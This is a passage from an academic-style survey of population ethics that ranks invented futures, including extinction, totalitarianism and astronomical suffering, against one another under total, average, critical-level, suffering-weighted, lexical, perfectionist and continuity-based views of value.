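If the range runs from 0 to 2, the total and critical-level columns of the table show how each future compares with extinction. Flourishing, recovered collapse and comfortable powerlessness are positive in both columns, so they are better than extinction. Brutal totalitarianism and astronomical suffering are negative in both, so they are worse. Pre-industrial survival, harsh totalitarianism and the mediocre future are positive in one and negative in the other, so they are incomparable with extinction, which is different from being equally good. If the mediocre future were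 exactly as good as extinction, raising its average welfare from 0.5 to 0.6 would make it better than extinction, but on this view the two would still be incomparable.

In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga attribute incomparability between outcomes to the difficulty of determining what makes a life valuable and of comparing the welfare of different people. Broome instead treats the range as indeterminate, so there is no definite answer to where in it the critical level lies.

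A critical range that starts at zero and extends high enough avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but it leaves more pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, it ranks the mediocre future neither above nor below brutal totalitarianism, though most people would want it ranked above.

*On the survival of humanity* (2017) discusses Broome's own objection that neutrality is greedy, because adding supposedly neutral lives can cancel out a real improvement. For example, comfortable powerlessness is better than extinction on every critical level from 0 to 2. If we add 1,000 units of life at the mediocre level, the total is 570 with a critical level of 0 and −1,450 with a critical level of 2, so the combined future is incomparable with extinction. Adding more than 4,000 such units would make flourishing incomparable with extinction too. A long future would probably contain many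 lives within the range, so the view may not tell us whether most realistic futures are better than extinction.

### When the past sets the standard

On the average view, pre-industrial survival is worse than extinction because it lowers average welfare from 2 to about 1.9. Comfortable powerlessness contains the same amount of life but is better than extinction because it raises the average to about 2.5. Both futures are judged against the average welfare of past people, whom neither future affects.

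Greaves notes that this violates the mere addition principle, which says that adding people with lives worth living does not make the world worse if no one else is made worse off. Many people reject that principle on reflection, she says, but the sadistic conclusion is harder to accept, and the average view implies it too. Adding ten units of life at −2 would lower the average to 1.64, while adding the 100 units of harsh totalitarianism at +1 would lower it to 1.5.

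The average view can also favour survival in terrible conditions. Parfit imagined a hell in which most people's lives are much worse than nothing and any children they have will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children, since they would raise the average. Most philosophers find this extremely implausible, but Mogensen and his colleagues found that other people's intuitions are less clear. People who compared concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable lives if that raised the average. When asked in the abstract, people tended to say that creating such lives would be bad, though only mildly (a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 4 was neutral).

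An average past welfare of 2 is also a generous assumption, because most of those who have ever lived were not human. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that about 10^11 humans have ever lived. If 10^11 mammals have been alive at any one time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them have been replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20. Most of these animals lived briefly, so the average welfare of the past is probably close to zero, and Tarsney and Thomas think it is likely to be slightly negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Pre-industrial survival, harsh totalitarianism and the mediocre future would then raise the average and rank above extinction after all.

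Tarsney and Thomas also prove that, as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. In the table, the two views disagree about whether brutal totalitarianism ranks above the mediocre future. If the past contained more than about 227 units of life, instead of 100, at a welfare of 2, the average view would also rank brutal totalitarianism higher.

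On the average view, the size of the past population also affects how much extinction matters. In one of their examples, 10^10 people are alive now, and 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2 will exist only if humanity avoids catastrophe. They compare the gain from securing that future with the gain from raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5. The first gain is about twice as large as the second if there is no past population, about 4,000 times as large if 10^13 individuals with an average welfare of zero have already lived, and about 40 million times as large if 10^20 have. The last ratio is almost exactly what the matching critical-level view gives.

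An average utilitarian might reply that only the future counts, since we cannot affect the past. But then extinction has no value to compare with survival, because average welfare is undefined when no one exists. Tarsney and Thomas object that accepting this reply also means giving up the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. Giving animals less weight doesn't help much either. Counting only mammals, and weighting each by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, they still estimate a past population equivalent to about 2.3 × 10^13 people, more than a thousand times the number alive today.

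Variable-value theories are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply the average welfare of everyone who ever lives by g(n), where n is the number of those lives and g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The results depend on how quickly g flattens. One simple choice for g(n) is n / (n + k). When k is 1,000, g flattens slowly, and the invented futures rank in the same order as on the total view. When k is 10, the futures that rank below extinction on the average view also do so here. Variable-value theories avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they imply the sadistic conclusion because they behave like the average view when populations are large.

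### Farmed and wild animals

Counting farmed animals, which the table leaves out, could turn a positive future negative on the total view. Farms in the United States alone produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007. If the mediocre future contained one unit of farmed-animal life for each unit of human life, at a net welfare of −0.6, the animals would contribute −600 and the total would fall from +500 to −100.

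The two-part measure of welfare offers a way to resist this conclusion. If the best human lives contain higher goods and the chickens' lives are only slightly bad in the ordinary way, no number of chickens could outweigh the human lives. Mogensen thinks this is reasonable if a broiler's life is only barely not worth living. But the same rule applies however bad the chickens' lives are, provided that all the badness is a matter of ordinary pleasure and pain. A future with a modest amount of human art and science would then be acceptable however much animal agony it contained, which seems a serious drawback for a way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

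Counting wild animals can reverse how harsh totalitarianism ranks against extinction on both the total and critical-level views, so the two views still disagree. On the total view, harsh totalitarianism becomes worse than extinction if the animals it crowds out would have had more than 100 units of net welfare. Suppose they would have had 200, from 500 units of life at 0.4 each. With a critical level of 2, those animals would count for −800 and the regime for −100, so survival becomes better than extinction.

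Mogensen argues that the critical-level view has strange implications for wild animals, most of which probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. Human destruction of wildlife would then count in humanity's favour, and the fact that only humans could one day save the biosphere from a brightening sun would not. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson suggest a lower critical level for species whose members have less sense of a past and a future, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. But if the level for ants is zero, a sufficiently large number of ants with barely positive lives would be better than any human population, which brings back the repugnant conclusion.

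### Where zero lies, and whether history will be worth it

On the total view, all these verdicts depend on where we put the welfare zero point. Raising it by one unit has the same effect as adding a critical level of 1. Pre-industrial survival and harsh totalitarianism would fall to 0, level with extinction, and the mediocre future would fall to −500.

Philosophers do not agree on what a neutral life is. Thornley lists several definitions, some of which compare a life with not existing, others with a life that is neutral at every moment, and others with one that contains nothing good or bad. Asking people how happy they are does not settle the matter either. In surveys that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people worldwide said they were very happy or quite happy. Critics such as Benatar think people exaggerate, and a happy answer doesn't show how far above neutral the person is. Tännsjö has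 suggested that many people's lives may be only barely worth living. If he is right, any critical level above neutral could put much of present-day humanity below it.

In the last section of the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit expressed a tentative hope that the good in future history will outweigh the bad. He wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen observes that "might" is much weaker than "will".

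Someone with Parfit's doubts could try to express them as probabilities, such as a 10% chance that survival leads to flourishing, an 85% chance of the mediocre future and a 5% chance of astronomical suffering. On the total view, survival then has an expected value of 800 + 425 − 400 = +825, so it is better than extinction. On the average view, with the invented past, the expected average is about 0.93, compared with 2 for extinction. On the critical-level view, the expected value is 600 − 1,275 − 500 = −1,175. Most of the loss on this view comes from the mediocre future, even though the average life in it is worth living.

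## How does giving suffering more weight change the ranking?

The rankings so far give a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. Many people think suffering matters more. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and Mogensen finds something compelling in the underlying idea that suffering calls for a moral response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not.

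We can build this thought into the sums by multiplying suffering by a weight k, greater than one, before subtracting it. If a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, its value on a suffering-weighted view is

H − k × S

Extinction still has a value of zero, so a future ranks below extinction once k exceeds H / S, its ratio of happiness to suffering. The table gives this break-even weight for each of the invented futures, and the value of each future when k is 3.

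| Outcome | Total happiness | Total suffering | Break-even weight | Value when k is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 | +6,000 |
| Recovered collapse | 8,910 | 990 | 9 | +5,940 |
| Comfortable powerlessness | 80 | 10 | 8 | +50 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | −70 |
| Harsh totalitarianism | 400 | 300 | 1.33 | −500 |
| Brutal totalitarianism | 300 | 500 | 0.6 | −1,200 |
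| Mediocre future | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1.11 | −8,500 |
| Astronomical suffering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 | −26,000 |

The mediocre future is the first to drop below extinction as k rises. Someone who thinks suffering counts just 12% more than happiness would prefer extinction to it. Pre-industrial survival and harsh totalitarianism soon follow, but no other future drops below extinction until k reaches 8. So people who disagree about whether suffering matters twice or seven times as much as happiness would agree about which of these futures are worse than extinction.

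Whether a future ranks below extinction depends only on its ratio, not on how much life it contains. The amount of life does matter when we compare two bad futures. The mediocre future ranks below brutal totalitarianism once k exceeds about 1.18, because it contains ten times as much life and nine times as much total suffering. The critical-level view gave the same surprising order.

It also matters whether k applies within lives or only between them. Suppose a pre-industrial farmer has 5 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and is glad to be alive. With k at 3, her life has a value of −7, so her existence makes the world worse. A defender of weights could reply that each person should decide how to weigh happiness against suffering in her own life, and that k should apply only when we weigh one person's misery against another's happiness. The farmer then counts as +1, and only lives that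 are bad for the people who live them get the extra weight. On that version, we can't rank the futures from the table, because it gives totals and doesn't show who bears the suffering.

### How much weight people give to suffering

To measure how people weigh happiness against suffering, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans online to imagine a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some people are always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest are always extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants gave the percentage who would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. In the other version, everyone alternates between the two states, and participants gave the percentage of time that would have to be happy. The average answers from the final sample of 474 were almost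 the same, about 76% for people and 75% for time.

If the two kinds of experience are equally intense, these answers imply a weight of about 3. But the researchers point out that participants may have thought torture contains more suffering than falling in love contains happiness, in which case their answers are compatible with the symmetric view.

The next experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale designed to rule this out. It ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with +1 and −1 only slightly better or worse than neutral. Each participant saw one of four combinations. The last column below shows roughly what the symmetric view would require if "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1.

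| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required on the symmetric view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

In the first two rows, people gave suffering extra weight, and more when the stakes were extreme. No single weight fits the other two rows. Taken literally, the third implies that suffering counts about a twentieth as much as happiness, and the fourth that it counts about 160 times as much. Participants seem to have wanted a clear majority of happy people, however intense the happiness or suffering was. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people don't weigh suffering and happiness equally, but weak evidence about the size of k.

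Caviola and colleagues also describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman. Its 14 participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. In a second version, the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. These answers concern what people would be willing to do, and someone may refuse to hurt a stranger without believing that the resulting world would be worse.

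### Counting only suffering

As k grows, happiness matters less and less, and in the limit only suffering counts. This is pure negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering. Popper's remarks inspired it, though he later rejected that reading of them.

If only suffering counts, the total suffering column of the first table gives the ranking. Extinction is best, at 0, followed by comfortable powerlessness at 10 and pre-industrial survival at 40. Flourishing, at 1,000, ranks below brutal totalitarianism, at 500, because it has ten times as much life, which contains twice as much suffering in total. Recovered collapse ranks slightly above flourishing because the interruption leaves less life. If suffering has a finite weight k, flourishing falls below brutal totalitarianism only when k exceeds 17.4.

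The usual objection comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*. In his example, a ruler has a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought we would certainly regard the act as wicked.

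Mogensen notes that killing every human would end human suffering, but other animals would go on suffering, perhaps in greater numbers. Smart's conclusion therefore follows more directly if the weapon kills every creature that can suffer.

People who use Smart's case against negative utilitarianism often prefer traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism faces cases at least as bad. It implies that killing everyone painlessly would be right if the killer could replace them with beings whose happiness exceeded their suffering by a larger margin. On the invented numbers, this would mean killing everyone under harsh totalitarianism, with a net total of 100, to bring about the mediocre future, with a net total of 500. A negative utilitarian would object that the replacement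 raises total suffering from 300 to 4,500.

Knutsson finds killing harder to excuse on traditional utilitarian grounds. We accept some killing that prevents something worse, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting an attacker, but killing people to create happier ones seems much less acceptable. He also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room and no one to help them, and a new species might evolve and spread through space. He thinks AI is the technology most likely to kill everyone, and it might go on to create vastly more beings that suffer. Traditional utilitarians can make similar practical points about their own cases.

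This reply works against someone who chooses traditional over negative utilitarianism because of Smart's example, but it does little against people who reject both theories because they think killing everyone would wrong the victims. Those people can still ask how the outcomes rank, since someone can believe that an empty world would be better and also that it would be wrong to kill everyone to bring it about.

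A harder case for the ranking is a paradise that contains one brief, mild pain. Pure negative utilitarianism ranks it below an empty world. Knutsson responds by denying that there is any positive well-being to lose. In his own experience, even major accomplishments brought mainly relief, and nothing he would place above neutral. If he is right about everyone, all the happiness figures in the table should be zero. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and thinks the disagreement may be too basic to argue about further.

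*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead revises the theory to base value on needs, so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Lexical views hold that happiness can make up for toothache but that nothing can make up for torture. The name comes from dictionary order, in which a later letter matters only if the earlier letters are the same. Likewise, on these views, happiness affects how two outcomes rank only if they are equally bad in terms of the worst suffering.

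*Pessimism about the Future* defends one such view as reasonable, using the case of an asteroid that would permanently end all sentient life on Earth. If the asteroid misses, the future will contain billions of hours of agony. The paper focuses on a single hour of severe torture by electric shock, and claims that it is as reasonable to think no quantity of good experiences could counterbalance that hour as to think some quantity could. If no quantity could, the asteroid's impact would be good overall. The paper leaves open whether this is so, and allows that an equally reasonable optimist might think some experience is good enough to outweigh any amount of suffering.

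The main objection to the lexical view is that pains form a spectrum. A long series of hours could begin with the pain of a hangnail and end with torture, with each hour very slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a slight increase must turn a pain that enough happiness could outweigh into one that no amount could. Defenders reply that we can know a smooth head is bald and a full head of hair is not without knowing which lost hair makes someone bald. But this shows only that we can be confident about the ends of the series. Losing a single hair makes almost no difference to anything, while on the lexical view a tiny increase in pain makes an unlimited difference to what could compensate for it.

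The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, points out that a threshold can be abrupt even if the step across it is small. A barely unpleasant state is only slightly worse than a neutral one, yet it is worse than any number of neutral states. That is true, but it is because neutral states aren't bad at all, whereas pains just short of agony are.

The lexical view faces a second problem when the hour of torture is divided up. Choosing painless death over a long, happy life that begins with an hour of torture may seem reasonable, but refusing the happy life would look like a mistake if the 3,600 seconds of torture came years apart. A defender of the lexical view can reply that this judgment underrates how bad the scattered seconds are in total, or that much of the horror of torture is the dread of what comes next, which isolated seconds don't contain. The second reply seems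 stronger, though it suggests that scattered seconds may not be torture in the relevant sense.

Most people who make these judgements have never been tortured, and those who have may not be able to recall how bad it was. Henry Sidgwick found it much easier to remember dreading seasickness than the nausea itself. This is a reason to be less confident in any weight given to agony, whether high or low.

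### Mogensen's argument, premise by premise

Mogensen (2022) shows in *The weight of suffering* that a lexical view about whole lives follows from assumptions that each look plausible. On this view, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives we add with it.

The argument relies on three rules for comparing populations. Completeness means that for any two populations, at least one is as good as the other. Transitivity is the condition that the scale of gambles also required. Separability means that adding the same people to both populations never changes how they compare.

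It also needs two premises about misery:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. For any group of good lives, enough lives that are not worth living would outweigh it, even if each of them is only slightly bad.

If we deny the first premise, we seem to be committed to the reverse repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living is worse than ten billion people in constant agony. If we deny the second, we have to accept that some lives are so good that we should tolerate any number of slightly bad lives for their sake.

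Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as a million slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as two million slightly bad ones, and so on, until ten billion tortured lives were at least as good as 10^16 slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so by completeness one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

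Next, take any group of wonderful lives. By the second premise, adding them along with enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, is worse than adding nobody. We have just seen that one tortured life is worse than that trillion, so replacing the trillion with it makes the outcome worse still. Adding the wonderful lives together with a single tortured life therefore makes the world worse.

Mogensen does not ask us to accept this view. Its greatest problem is that it appears to make extinction desirable, because some future life will almost certainly be terrible enough to cross the threshold. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever cross it, or reply that we might have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which populations are better. Mogensen expects many people to find the implication unacceptable anyway.

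Some people think Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports the lexical view. The happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in a filthy cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because what the city does to the child is wrong. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it is hard to see as an attempt to make the world better. When he imagines instead that the child suffers in a far-off country for unrelated reasons, but that rescuing her would destroy the city, he no longer has the same reaction.

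Giving up one of the general rules doesn't help much. Mogensen cannot take abandoning transitivity seriously. If we gave up separability, the value of adding people could depend on distant populations that we can't affect. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Completeness is easier to doubt, but without it we can still derive a weaker version of the conclusion, on which ten billion tortured lives outweigh any number of good ones. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28. To expect fewer than ten billion tortured lives among them, we would have to think that each person's chance of such a life was below one in 10^18.

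The two premises about misery remain, and the total view rejects the first. On the invented numbers, 800,000 units of life at a welfare of −0.01 would be exactly as bad as astronomical suffering. Someone could also refuse to rank the tortured population against the slightly bad one, but Mogensen shows that this helps little, because it would follow that if the future held enough tortured lives, wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than letting it continue, however many blissful lives the future also held.

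The second premise fails if welfare has higher and ordinary parts, as in the two-part measure that the total view can use to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a related version that also avoids the reverse repugnant conclusion. Mogensen thinks that whether the premise holds may determine whether the world is good even now. There are roughly 10^16 ants, and a cod may produce a million or more young, most of which die early. If such lives are slightly bad and the premise is true, suffering could easily outweigh happiness today, but if the premise is false, the best human lives could outweigh all of them. Rejecting the premise seems the most promising option for someone who wants to avoid the lexical conclusion without accepting the reverse repugnant conclusion. But, as with farmed chickens, it implies that no amount of ordinary pain could outweigh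 a modest amount of art and science.

### Miserable lives count, happy lives don't

The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding miserable lives makes an outcome worse, while adding happy lives makes it neither better nor worse. It fits a common belief that it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be full of agony, but that we have no duty to have a child just because it would be happy.

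The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that this view favours extinction. Suppose a generation can either have children or let humanity die out. Among billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. Under this view, their misery is a reason not to have children, and the happiness of the others carries no weight.

Mogensen's 2023 survey shows that this conclusion relies on a further premise, that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. People who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject that premise. The table below combines his examples. The numbers are lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

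| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | – |
| C | 4 | 4 | – |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 1 | – |
| G | 5 | 5 | – |

B is the same as A except that it adds Beom-seok, whose life is worth living, so according to the asymmetry B is not worse than A. C contains the same people as B, with more total welfare shared equally, so C is better than B. C is therefore not worse than A, since otherwise B would be worse than A too. But C differs from A only in that Afryea loses one unit, which is bad, and Beom-seok is added, which is neutral, so a bad change and a neutral one together are not worse overall. This is the greedy neutrality that Broome objected to, except that here the happy life cancels out a loss instead of an improvement.

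The same reasoning applies to Holtug's case. D adds two people with lives worth living to A, so A is not better than D. E is plausibly better than D, since Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses two. If so, A is not better than E, even though E adds a miserable life along with a happy one. A future with some miserable people among many happy ones therefore need not be worse than extinction.

Frick, who had accepted greedy neutrality, later tried to avoid the result about A and C. He proposed that how two outcomes rank can depend on what else we could choose. When C is available, choosing B is unjust to Beom-seok, so B is worse than A after all. Mogensen replies that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them, and then the ranking has no alternatives to depend on.

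Mogensen argues that Benatar's case against having children has the same weak point. Benatar holds that pain in a life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, while pleasure is no advantage, because nobody is deprived if it never comes about. He infers that any life with some pain is worse than never existing. Suppose Csaba would have 5 units of welfare in the first half of his life and −1 in the second. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure without pain, say 1 unit in each half, is no worse than never existing. But the life with 5 and −1 seems better for Csaba than the mildly pleasant one, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that some pain can be worth bearing for greater happiness later in the same life.

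Greedy neutrality is also a problem for people who want to defend survival. G adds a happy Beom-seok to A and changes nothing else, so G is not better than A. G is better than F because its total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. So F cannot be better than A, even though Afryea is better off in F and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Beom-seok. Similarly, someone might value humanity's survival for its history or culture rather than for the happy lives it would bring. Adding billions of happy people could cancel that value too, leaving survival no better than extinction.

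Relatively few ordinary people seem to hold the asymmetry in its strict form. Caviola and colleagues describe a study in which the economist Dean Spears asked whether a couple thinking about having a child should consider that the child's life would be full of happiness, or that it would be full of suffering. Nearly 75% of participants thought both facts were morally relevant, and only 15% thought just the suffering was. Caviola and colleagues found in their own experiments that people think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

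### Risks defined by the amount of suffering

The definition of an s-risk in the first section compares future suffering with all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. Some people instead call an amount of suffering astronomical if it is large compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. If we already expect a vast amount of future suffering, an event might cause far more suffering than has occurred in all of history and still add too little to count under the second standard.

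People usually sort s-risks by how the suffering would come about. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a by-product of something else. For example, AI systems whose goals give no weight to suffering might spread through space and run enormous numbers of worker programs or simulations containing minds that suffer. Factory farming is a much smaller precedent, since farmers want cheap meat and the animals suffer as a result. In agential s-risks, someone causes the suffering on purpose, out of cruelty, for an ideology, or to carry out a threat against an opponent who cares about the victims. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no one causes, such as that of wild animals on a great many planets. Human extinction would prevent the suffering we would have caused, but it would also end any chance of our relieving natural suffering elsewhere.

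These definitions depend on the amount of suffering and do not subtract happiness, so a future that is very good on balance can contain an s-risk. A future with 10^30 people, of whom one in a million lives in agony, would contain 10^24 lives of agony, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^20 vertebrates that Tarsney and Thomas estimate have ever lived. Even if each of those lives were as bad as a thousand happy lives are good, together they would cancel only 0.1% of the happy lives' value. On the symmetric view, this is a near-best future, and nothing in it is an existential catastrophe. On a suffering-weighted view, it would rank below extinction only if k exceeded about 1,000. On Mogensen's lexical view, a single life of agony would be enough to rank it below extinction, if that life was bad enough to cross the threshold.

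## How do accounts based on achievement, freedom or continuity rank the outcomes?

The rankings so far are all based on how much happiness and suffering a future contains. But someone might regret extinction because it would end music and science, or a history that many generations had carried on. Accounts of value based on reasons like these rank the same outcomes differently, and some leave it unclear where extinction belongs.

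### Adding up excellence, or averaging it

Perfectionism holds that excellence in pursuits such as art, science, politics and sport is valuable in itself, apart from any happiness it brings. In Thomas Hurka's 1993 version, excellence means fully developing the capacities central to human nature. Mogensen illustrates the difference between excellence and welfare with Achilles, who must choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home.

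Excellence seems to have no negative counterpart in the way that pleasure has pain, because nobody can develop a human capacity to a degree below zero. So if we add up all the excellence in a future, the total can't be lower than the zero that extinction would add. If we instead average excellence over everyone who ever lives, a future can rank below extinction if its people achieve less on average than past people did.

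The table keeps the invented amounts of life and adds an invented level of excellence for each future. The past again contains 100 units of life, now with an average excellence of 5. The harsh regime here is creative and works its subjects hard to pay for laboratories and opera houses.

| Outcome | Amount of life | Excellence per unit | Sum of future excellence | Average, including the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
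| Flourishing | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 7.73 |
| Recovered collapse | 990 | 8 | 7,920 | 7.72 |
| Mediocre future | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 5.91 |
| Harsh but creative totalitarianism | 100 | 6 | 600 | 5.50 |
| Brutal totalitarianism | 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.00 |
| Astronomical suffering | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Comfortable powerlessness | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4.73 |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.64 |
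| Extinction | 0 | – | 0 | 5.00 |

Pre-industrial survival ranks slightly above extinction on the sum method and slightly below it on the average method. It scores low because of what Hurka calls the single-peak principle, which says that the first person to climb a mountain or prove a theorem achieves the most, and each repetition is worth less, until further ones are worth nothing. People who never regained advanced science would mostly be repeating what others had already done. Mogensen adds that on this principle even a splendid civilization would eventually decline, unless the stock of possible achievements is very large.

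The creative regime ranks above extinction on both methods, so a perfectionist could tolerate it. Comfortable powerlessness does much worse, because people whose every need is met may stop striving. Mogensen mentions *Brave New World* and *WALL-E* as versions of this fear. According to the philosopher Wallace, Nietzsche also worried that conditions that satisfy the basic needs of the masses could stifle culture.

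These sums give a future of astronomical suffering a score of 100, ten times that of pre-industrial survival, because a few of its inhabitants achieve something. Hardly anyone could accept this result. Hurka leans towards the view that excellence is the only good but doesn't adopt it, and this case is a good reason not to. Once suffering counts too, the ranking depends on how we weigh it against excellence, and perfectionism by itself doesn't supply the weights.

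Hurka thinks that averaging, or a variable-value rule, suits excellence better than adding. Mogensen illustrates this by suggesting that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*, and taken up winemaking. By the same reasoning, humanity might do better to end its history early than to continue in comfort while achieving less. But Coppola would have gone on living and making wine, whereas extinction ends everything, so the intuition about his career gives only weak support to the conclusion about humanity.

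Parfit seems to have compared futures by their highest achievements alone, and he expected those achievements to come in future centuries. By that test, a future that never surpassed Shakespeare or Bach would be just as good as extinction, and a single supreme work could make a future under almost any regime better than extinction.

Perfectionism also has trouble with very long futures because it measures people against human nature, which can change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, comfort has turned humanity's descendants into the small, simple-minded Eloi. Because the Eloi no longer have higher capacities, they can't be faulted for leaving them undeveloped. Hurka's version therefore seems to imply that nothing regrettable has happened, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. People under the permanent care of AI systems might adapt in the same way, and their score would then rise because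 they had fewer capacities to develop.

### Humanity as a shared project

Robert Adams questions whether we can rank whole futures, with entirely different people in them, as better or worse at all. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a response to Parfit, Adams (1989) proposes that we start from a commitment people generally share, to "the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, particular artistic and cultural traditions, and our interest in our children's and grandchildren's lives. On his view, we have reason to favour whatever helps the project along. Adams thinks continuity matters in human history as it does in a single life, where we care how the parts fit together as well as how pleasant each one is.

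The amount of life matters much less on this account. Adams thinks more people would be good if there were only a few tens of thousands. But there were about four billion when he wrote, and he found it hard to see how adding people merely as vessels for happiness would improve anything. Pre-industrial survival therefore ranks well above extinction. The survivors would have lost most of science, but they could still raise children, pass on stories and songs, and argue about justice. Bostrom, applying Adams's view, says an existential catastrophe would either end the project or drastically curtail its scope, and that we have a strong reason to avoid both. How an outcome ranks depends on which of the two it does.

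Under a dictatorship, the answer depends on how the regime treats the past. A regime that left archives, languages and family traditions alone would curtail the project. One that burned the archives, banned the old languages and taught children that history began with its own founding would arguably end it, even if billions of people were still alive. Wallace's account of love for humanity supports a similar view. He argues that the object of this love is more than a biological species, because it includes the cultural and personal meanings that the species has sustained through its history. He also holds that this love gives us no direct reason to be concerned about the fate of individual future people. An uncomfortable result is that a regime that protected the museums but starved the public might rank above a kinder one that had lost all knowledge of the past.

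A future in which people live comfortably but AI systems decide what happens to humanity is harder to rank. Adams writes that a person's future belongs to her partly because it is hers to shape. People in this outcome would still have their culture and descendants, but if Adams's point also applies to humanity, it is less clear that the human project would still be theirs.

Samuel Scheffler's account is close to Adams's but includes an explicit condition. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that our existing attachments give us reasons to want the chain of generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Greaves's review of the book sorts these reasons into four groups. First, many of our activities would lose value if nobody came after us. Second, many of us love humanity. Third, extinction would destroy other things we value, such as beautiful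 singing, friendship and jokes. Fourth, we and future people depend on each other, since their existence gives value to what we do now.

Some of these reasons weaken faster than others as conditions get worse. Friendship and jokes would survive under most tyrannies, but a medical researcher might take little comfort in her work benefiting only a dictator's inner circle. Because of Scheffler's condition, his reasons clearly favour a good future over extinction, but they don't clearly favour a wretched future over extinction.

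Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found an alternative to the utilitarian account. If Scheffler is describing what people already care about, we can still ask why we should love humanity. If we love it because future people's lives matter, his reasons rest on the same facts as the utilitarian's, and the outcomes are again ranked by welfare. Hiller, who thinks the argument of Scheffler's 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife* is fallacious, also reads it as an attempt to show us what we already value.

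### Keeping what we have

In an essay in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing things of value. He thought it a mistake to destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, because that would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty. A large enough gain can outweigh this bias. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick applies a similar idea to humanity, which he considers valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. He argues that the right response to something valuable includes wanting it to last. This would explain why people want humanity to go on indefinitely but don't want the Earth to hold as many people as possible.

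On this account, almost any recognisably human survival ranks above extinction. That includes harsh totalitarianism and pre-industrial survival, which the critical-level view ranked below extinction, because the people in them are still human. A magnificent future may rank lower if our descendants have become so alien that we would no longer count them as what we wanted to keep.

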